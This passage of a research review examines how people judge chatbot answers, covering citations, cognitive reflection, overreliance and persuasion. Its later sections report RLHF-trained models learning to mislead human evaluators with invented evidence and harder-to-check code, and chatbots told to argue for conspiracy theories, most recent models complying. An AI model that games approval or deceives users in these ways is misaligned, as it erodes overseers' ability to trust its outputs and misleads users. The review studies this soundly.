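In the health study, people used headings and summaries mainly to decide what to read. This saves effort, but readers can't notice flaws in the parts they skip. Four of the older participants lost confidence when the chatbot used unfamiliar medical terms, because they assumed it had misunderstood them. In the jargon experiments, by contrast, technical terms made circular explanations more satisfying. One participant in the health study was wary of the chatbot's tone: "It sounds so sure, but I don't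 know if it's right." In experiments, confident wording has generally made people more accepting, so noticing the tone may not be enough to resist it.

Nine of the 16 participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought ChatGPT's responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some said they thought so because the responses were set out in steps, and others because the responses cited sources.

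People who care about sources don't always find them useful. Three participants in the health study asked for references, but some of the references were research papers they couldn't follow, which made one person less convinced. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbots asked for reliable references, such as government websites, but gave good credibility scores to answers with mediocre references.

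Gut feeling is probably least reliable where non-experts need it most. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to spot implausible answers, especially when checking isn't feasible, but warn that it can also create unwarranted confidence. In the Theta experiment, one participant wrote that without sources, "my gut was my best answer," but most people's intuition was wrong on these questions.

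### Do people check as often as they say?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, most commonly by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Only 14 people said they always checked, whereas 38% said so in the survey by Ryser and colleagues. The two surveys had different samples and asked different questions. The American survey asked about seven specific kinds of check, which may have made people less likely to say they always checked.

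Kim and colleagues recorded whether people opened the sources in the Theta experiment. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. When Theta was wrong, most people who had opened a source also got the question wrong, but they were right more often (37.0%) than people who hadn't (24.2%). The sources probably helped, but the people who opened them may also have been more careful or already suspicious.

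In written comments from the same experiment, 29 participants said they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no sources. Yet on average, people agreed with 77% of answers without sources and 75% of answers with them. Some people may have followed that rule while others rejected answers after finding a conflict in the sources, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

The comments fit the behaviour better for contradictions. People rejected wrong answers more often when the explanations contradicted themselves, which amounts to about 21 extra rejections. Similarly, 19 people said that contradictions had made them disagree, although the match could be a coincidence.

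### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can raise trust even if nobody looks at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. Each citation was a number in square brackets that showed a web address when the person hovered over it. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses that the researchers had picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

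People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and may have read a source for even fewer. When they moved the mouse over random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

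People generally trusted answers less when they checked them. The researchers had expected this, because they define trust partly as a willingness not to monitor someone. But they didn't assign people to check, so the experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust or low trust led people to check. Either way, the higher trust in cited answers can't have come mainly from reading the sources.

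A comment from one of the eight young Americans whom Warren and colleagues interviewed suggests why. The participant said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research for its answer. The same person had also seen chatbots link to websites that didn't exist.

### What chat records add

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify users' replies in almost half a million exchanges from real conversations. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% questioned or disputed it. This figure doesn't measure how often users checked successfully, because it includes replies like "Are you sure?" and misses anything users looked up elsewhere without mentioning it. The conversations may also not be typical, because people had chosen to share them.

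Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In a tenth of the longer ones, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the checkable answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than writing help (5.2%). This fits people's reports that they check more in some situations than in others, although the records don't show how much was at stake.

The records also suggest that users often have no link to open. About 32% of the chatbots' answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that about a third of the detected appeals to authority were false alarms. The second may be too low, because the saved conversations don't always preserve the links that users saw. Even so, someone who takes "studies show" as a sign that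 an answer is well sourced may often be relying on the wording alone.

### Why self-reports miss cues

People can only tell us how they spotted the errors they noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, the 58% who named poor content were thinking of hallucinations they had noticed. They would have nothing to report about a false claim with no visible flaw, like the one about the coiled cable. Another 14% of respondents weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

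People may also not realise how much a cue affects them. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The researchers added signals of high or low confidence to many of the screenshots, regardless of whether the answer was right.

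Among people who saw such a signal, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. It was also 3.77 for answers marked as high-confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. An uninformative signal therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, perhaps because participants had no decision to make and nothing at stake. But in the team's separate survey, about 95% of people had said they were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy.

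People may misunderstand a cue even when they know they use it. The interviewees wanted chatbots to state their confidence, but they disagreed about what a figure like 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so the user wouldn't need to.

People's explanations of their own mistakes can be wrong too. Half of the programmers blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between programmers' expertise in a topic and whether they missed errors in it. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a real relation.

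People's answers to general questions about their habits seem especially unreliable. Participants in the health study scored an average of 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about how well they monitored their own thinking, but during the sessions they struggled to decide which parts of an answer mattered and whether to trust them. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, then admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically.

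Taking part in a study can also change what people do and say. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where sources were available, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Being watched may explain some of this gap, but many of the think-aloud participants had also asked for the sources themselves, often after the researchers suggested it. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, an example of a hallucination made some respondents trust ChatGPT less while they were still answering questions about trust.

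Only some of these studies allow a comparison between what people said and what the same people did. Kim and colleagues collected clicks, answers and written reasons, while Kabir and colleagues combined a test of accuracy with interviews. The experiment on citations recorded behaviour and trust ratings, but did not ask people why they trusted an answer. Warren and colleagues used different people for their interviews, survey and experiment. A more direct test would vary a cue at random, measure its effect on people's decisions, and then ask the same people whether it had influenced them.

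## Are reflective people harder to mislead?

Some mistakes in AI explanations, such as the contradictions in the Theta experiment, take only a moment's thought to catch, yet people usually accepted the answers. Perhaps some people are more inclined than others to stop and question an answer that sounds right.

Psychologists often use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, to measure how inclined people are to reflect. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

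The answer that usually comes to mind first is 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. To find the right answer, call the price of the ball x dollars. The bat then costs x + 1 dollars, so:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Many adults who answer 10 cents could do this algebra, or at least add the two prices and notice that the total is wrong. Psychologists therefore treat the score as partly a sign of how willing people are to check a tempting answer. It also reflects ability. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) gave a seven-question version to 279 Canadian students. Those with higher scores also tended to have larger vocabularies and be better with numbers.

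A reflective reader might check a chatbot's answer much as one would add up the prices, by comparing two statements or asking whether a reason supports the conclusion. But reflection doesn't supply missing facts, such as how a coiled cable loses heat.

### Sentences that only sound deep

Pennycook and colleagues studied who is impressed by sentences that sound meaningful but aren't. They took ten sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events," from websites that string fashionable words together at random. One website used words from the tweets of the wellness author Deepak Chopra. Students rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

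The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students averaged above 3. Students with higher reflection scores tended to give lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.33 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation). Reflection therefore accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with vocabulary was slightly stronger (−0.37). *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later meta-analysis that also linked receptivity to lower cognitive ability and greater faith in intuition.

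People might give nonsense a high rating because they can't tell it from sense, or because they find nearly everything profound. These explanations correspond to poor discrimination and a low threshold for accepting an answer. To separate them, Pennycook and colleagues also asked people to rate motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain." They subtracted each person's average rating for nonsense from their average for the quotations. A large gap suggests that the person can tell the difference.

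In these later studies, the researchers replaced the reflection test with a similar set of problems based on common reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy. The table shows how scores on those problems correlated with the ratings.

| Correlation of reasoning score with | Study 3 (114 people) | Study 4 (232 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of nonsense | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Ratings of quotations | −0.12 | −0.14 |
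| Gap between the two | 0.23 | 0.10 |

In Study 3, better reasoners gave lower ratings mainly to the nonsense. In the larger Study 4, they gave lower ratings to both kinds of sentence, and the correlation between reasoning and the gap in ratings was small enough to be due to chance. That correlation was higher (0.19) among people who didn't know who Chopra was. Pennycook and colleagues describe the support for a link with detection as modest, which seems fair. People's ratings differ partly because some people are more easily impressed in general. In Study 3, a minority of participants found some depth in statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention."

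The gap is also an imperfect measure of discrimination, since it assumes that the quotations really are more profound than the nonsense. More importantly for readers of AI answers, none of these sentences offered any reasoning. Rating them is more like judging the circular explanations that jargon made more satisfying than like checking a worked solution that contains one false step.

### From nonsense to AI output

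We found no study that tested whether people who are impressed by such nonsense are also more likely to believe a chatbot's wrong answers. The closest experiment we found is in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), where 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their own investing behaviour. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology or personality psychology.

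People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's predictions too, as did people with stronger beliefs in the paranormal. A participant one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief rated the validity of the AI's prediction about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than a participant with average belief. Pennycook and colleagues had found that people with stronger paranormal beliefs also tend to be more receptive to nonsense.

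A combined measure of reflection and enjoyment of thinking had no significant effect on how valid people rated the AI's predictions. If anything, more analytical people rated them as slightly more valid. Whether the predictions were positive or negative mattered more. People who received negative predictions rated them 1.2 points less valid than people who received positive ones.

This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because participants judged claims about their own future and had nothing to check and no argument to follow. They were more like the students in a 1949 demonstration by the psychologist Bertram Forer. He gave every student the same vague personality sketch, taken from an astrology book, and all of them accepted at least eight of its 13 statements as accurate.

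### Reflection against deceptive explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reflective people are harder to mislead with explanations that argue for a conclusion. The 589 American participants each rated the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict on each one, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Some of the labels were wrong, and the explanations defended those too.

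Wrong labels misled people even without an explanation. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. If people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, honest explanations had less room to change them.

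After the headlines, participants answered three questions from an extended version of the reflection test. Their scores did not significantly affect how much wrong labels misled them, whether or not the labels came with explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that a system presented as a fact-checker might override the benefits of reflection.

The data are too weak to show that reflective people are harder to mislead, though a modest benefit of reflection is still possible. Three questions give only a rough measure of reflectiveness, and the analysis was exploratory. Three of the four estimates suggested a protective effect. The fourth was the added effect of explanations on false headlines, and there more reflective people seemed slightly easier to mislead.

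People who said they trusted the AI were misled more by wrong labels, but the extra effect of explanations was not significantly larger for them. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues think these people may overestimate their ability to judge the AI. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. They also rated their trust after the task, when they already knew how much they had relied on the AI.

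The explanation's logic also mattered. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles from its parks. "This is true because the council has banned all vehicles, including bicycles, from every park" would be valid, although its premise is false. "This is true because many cyclists use the parks" would be invalid, because the city could have many cyclists and no ban.

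On false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Explanations had raised belief by about that much on average, so an invalid one may have been little more convincing than the label alone. On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The experiment used only 28 deceptive explanations, so these comparisons depend on a few texts that may have differed in ways other than validity.

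The result for false headlines fits the evidence that readers respond to some flaws they can find in the text. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logic, but the result also shows the limits of doing so. A reader trained to notice that the cyclists prove nothing would still have no objection to the invented council decision.

### Reflection problems with an unreliable chatbot

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the reflection test problems as the task, and participants could consult a chatbot while solving them. The results therefore don't directly show how people with high reflection scores respond to AI advice. To measure individual differences, the researchers used short tests of trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful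 thinking).

Each person worked on seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked alone.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. On problems where it was set to give the right answer, they solved 71.0%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. On problems where it was set to give the wrong answer, they solved only 31.5%. They were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

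The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's advice after asking for it. We calculated d′ from these rates.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
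|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Without incentives and feedback, people followed about three quarters or more of the wrong advice when they had enough time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. The follow rates alone don't prove that people didn't think. Some may have worked through the problem, reached the tempting answer themselves and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. People working alone also got more than half of the problems wrong. But accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 31.5%, so the chatbot did lead some people to wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided.

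Incentives and feedback helped much more. With them, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time instead of 20.0%, and still followed slightly more of the right advice. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from 0.3 to 1.2, whereas most changes to explanations leave it about the same.

The money may have helped by giving people a reason to check, and the feedback by showing them that the chatbot was often wrong. The feedback may also have taught them that these problems have a catch, which would help them solve the next one by themselves. On a single problem without the chatbot, 64.2% of the people with incentives and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the others.

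Shaw and Nave always gave incentives and feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Both can probably matter. A larger reward alone reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, and the people who coped unusually well with the AI's mistakes on book reviews had received feedback.

But even with incentives and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the problems that the chatbot would answer incorrectly, probably fewer than they would have solved without it.

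### Which traits protected people?

Combining all three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimated that the odds of solving a problem were about 16 times as high when the chatbot's answer was right as when it was wrong. The less people depend on the chatbot, the smaller this ratio should be. We can use their estimates to calculate the ratio for people one standard deviation above average in each trait.

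| Person | Odds of solving a problem, chatbot right compared with wrong |
|---|---|
| Average in all three traits | 16 times as high |
| High need for cognition | 13 times |
| High fluid intelligence | 11 times |
| High trust in AI | 45 times |

People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, were only a little better protected from wrong advice. In the first experiment, they consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the advice they had asked for.

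Fluid intelligence was more protective overall, but this may be only weak evidence that it helps people judge explanations. People who score well on fluid intelligence tests are also more likely to solve the bat-and-ball problem themselves, which would give them an answer to compare with the chatbot's. Non-experts usually don't have an answer of their own.

Trust in AI made the largest difference. For someone one standard deviation below average in trust, the ratio would be only about 6. But participants in these experiments also rated their trust after the task. Trust may have led them to follow the chatbot, but people who had just followed it several times may also have inferred that they trusted it.

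### Giving up on "I don't know"

Besides accepting or correcting an answer, a reflective non-expert can admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

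The researchers deliberately used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly. In the first four experiments, people chose whether to see the AI's answer, while in the last experiment it appeared automatically. Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

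| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI / with AI | Correct, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

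With AI advice available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They also gave far fewer right answers, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as "I don't know" responses.

Money at stake made people somewhat more cautious. They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when they had the AI. In experiments 3 and 4, they declined to answer more often, but still much less often than people without the AI. In experiment 3, where the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, people with the AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

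Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people's main mistake may have been to believe the AI, and that the lack of "I don't know" answers followed from that belief. Under the payment rule, answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, people with the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without the AI, so it was reasonable for them to answer.

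The AI was almost always wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model was also told to answer briefly, so people had little or no reasoning to judge. The researchers chose unusual questions to make the model answer wrongly, but many people may have reasonably expected it to know about famous films. The results still matter for non-experts, because someone who can't check an answer often has no better response than "I don't know".

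### Traits or circumstances?

In these experiments, circumstances seem to matter more than thinking style. Reflection had no clear effect on how much deceptive explanations misled people, and need for cognition had only a small effect. Incentives and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected a chatbot's wrong advice, and access to an AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers.

The comparison is somewhat biased against traits. Researchers choose how strong to make an incentive, but they can only measure the differences between people that already exist, often with a few quick questions. Poor measurement makes a trait look less important than it is. Trust in AI may also be an exception, although we can't tell how much of its apparent effect came from people rating their trust afterwards.

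Still, the experiments with incentives suggest that the same person can be careful in one situation and careless in another, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the effort of checking would predict. Someone who scores high on a reflection test may therefore not examine a chatbot's answer late in the evening, when they want to heat a cold garage.

How much care helps depends on what people already know. A motivated person can work out that the chatbot is wrong about the bat-and-ball problem, but nobody could work out the colour of a uniform in a film by thinking harder. In experiments 3 and 4, money at stake made no difference to how many questions people answered correctly without the AI, but with the AI it raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, presumably because some people relied on their memory instead. For people who had never seen the film, care could at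 most turn a wrong answer into "I don't know". Even with money at stake, people with AI advice declined to answer no more than 8% of the time.

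## What happens when reasoning is shaped to convince?

In many of the experiments, researchers wrote the wrong answers, told a model to argue for them, or planted errors in correct solutions. In everyday use, chatbots make their own mistakes, and developers usually train them to give answers people approve of. This training could affect which mistakes readers see.

### How approval can favour hidden errors

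Developers usually train AI models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict how human raters would judge an answer, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. This discourages the mistakes that raters catch, but an answer with an error they miss earns the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 54 of those 60 answers. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 contain an obvious error, which raters miss 20% of the time, and 10 contain a hidden error, which they miss 80% of the time. The chatbot cannot find the right answers to these 40 questions, so training can only change how it gets them wrong. Each round of training makes each kind of error more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it.

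| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers with an obvious error | 30 | 17 | 6 |
| Wrong answers with a hidden error | 10 | 23 | 34 |
| Answers that raters approve | 68 | 76 | 82 |
| False acceptance rate | 35% | 54% | 71% |

Even if no one wants to mislead the raters, the developers would see approval rise from 68% to 82% with the chatbot no more accurate. The raters are just as careful as before, but their d′ has fallen from 1.7 to 0.7 because most of the errors they were good at catching have disappeared.

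The result depends on the assumption that the chatbot can't find the right answers. If it sometimes finds one, training will tend to favour it, because raters approve 90% of right answers and 80% of answers with hidden errors. Training would favour the hidden errors only if raters found the right answer less convincing, perhaps because its reasoning was hard to follow. The danger should therefore be greatest on questions that are too hard for both the chatbot and the raters.

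### A direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

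The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, and the 10 for programming were students who knew the programming language well. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a program they could run. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

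| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before / after | Judgements that were wrong, before / after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% | 14.3 points |

After training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading task and 18 points more often on programming.

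The last two columns show that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just readier to approve everything. Approving more answers of either kind raises the approval rate, but the error rate rises if those answers are wrong and falls if they are right. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, we can calculate that, of every 100 programs, people approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they approved about eight more wrong answers per 100 and one more right answer. Most of the explanations in earlier experiments also made people more accepting, but left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones roughly unchanged.

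Evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest why. Models already invented supporting evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence looked authoritative, and the models also picked quotations from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Their arguments, which before training might defend one option and then switch to the other, became more consistent, so readers had fewer contradictions to notice.

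The programs changed in a similar way. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. A clearer program from the untrained model passed 58%, but evaluators easily found its error.

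Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. People spent slightly longer checking the model's programs after it was trained (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), and they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and people's false acceptance rate rose much less. This supports the idea that the harm came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

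### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) describes serious problems in the code behind the reading result, which make that result less convincing. The program cut the passages so short during training that in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check the argument against the text.

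This is close to the assumption in our example, since a model that sees only the beginning of a story usually can't find the right answer but can learn to argue more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but they used a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed around 50%.

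Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to check a long text. That is a fair description of many raters, but their paper didn't mention the cuts and presented the training as standard practice.

The critique doesn't settle whether ordinary training makes errors harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors could have been more convincing than the original ones. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They mainly object to using this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is.

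The programming result seems somewhat more reliable. The reward matched evaluators' judgements almost as closely as evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it imitated hurried human checking reasonably well. But the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training a model on a poor reward can make people worse at judging its answers. We know of no study that has repeated the human evaluations with a newer model, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

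### Arguing for a false conclusion

Some people will also use AI to mislead on purpose. Danry and colleagues found that AI explanations could increase belief in false headlines, but their explanations were fixed texts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whole conversations. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

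The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the chatbot's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory. The first three rows each cover a separate study, and the last four come from the fourth study.

| Chatbot | Change when it argued for | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
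| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

With the first two chatbots, the average shifts were about the same size in both directions. If people could tell good arguments from bad ones in these conversations, the side with better evidence should have had a clear advantage. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check facts during a conversation, so they respond to whatever looks like a fact.

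In the first two studies, people also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. But an analysis of all four studies found that people rated the chatbot more highly overall when it argued against the theory, so these ratings don't show that people generally prefer misleading arguments.

The truth may have been somewhat more persuasive. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory lowered their belief by 40 points or more, while only 7% of those who heard the case for it raised theirs by that much. But belief started at an average of 55, so it had more room to fall than to rise, which might explain part of the difference.

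People were also more cautious about what they would say publicly. In the fourth study, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by about 24 points after they heard the case against it. The share rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it from any of the four chatbots. Participants wrote practice posts and said how likely they were to share them, but didn't publish anything.

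### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

A correction reversed the effect. After the first study, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points lower than before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but few users outside an experiment get an immediate, detailed correction from the source that misled them.

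Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds but made little difference to its ability to argue against them. One reason for the reduction is that it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version.

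An AI could make a misleading argument with few false statements by choosing true facts that look suspicious and leaving out the context that explains them. This is a serious problem for readers who judge an argument by checking its claims, because every claim may be true and readers often miss what has been left out.

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. It tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations, and people's belief in them fell on average. In this case, readers were protected by the model's behaviour rather than by their own judgement. The other three recent models mostly followed the instruction, so users can't assume that a capable chatbot will refuse.

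### Is it the style or the facts that persuades?

Forceful language may add little to an explanation. Marusich and colleagues compared AI predictions that had no explanation with predictions that had one of three kinds. They asked GPT-4o to write the explanations neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, but all three kinds were about the same length.

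People did not rely on the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected them to. Only people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw none (p = .03). The increase was weaker with persuasive explanations (p < .09), and reliance seemed to decline with extreme ones. Neither accuracy nor calibration differed clearly between the groups. People took longest to decide after extreme explanations, perhaps because the language made them suspicious. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them chances to discover that a forceful explanation could be wrong.

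Facts appear to be more persuasive than forceful language. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. The chatbots used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when researchers told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as it could.

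Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the number of claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and that people who made more claims were also more persuasive.

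This is good but not conclusive evidence that making more factual claims makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and a strategy that adds facts may also make an argument clearer or more relevant. Many political questions also have no right answer, so a person who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When instructed to provide facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so a reader would have about 20 seconds to check each of 25 claims.

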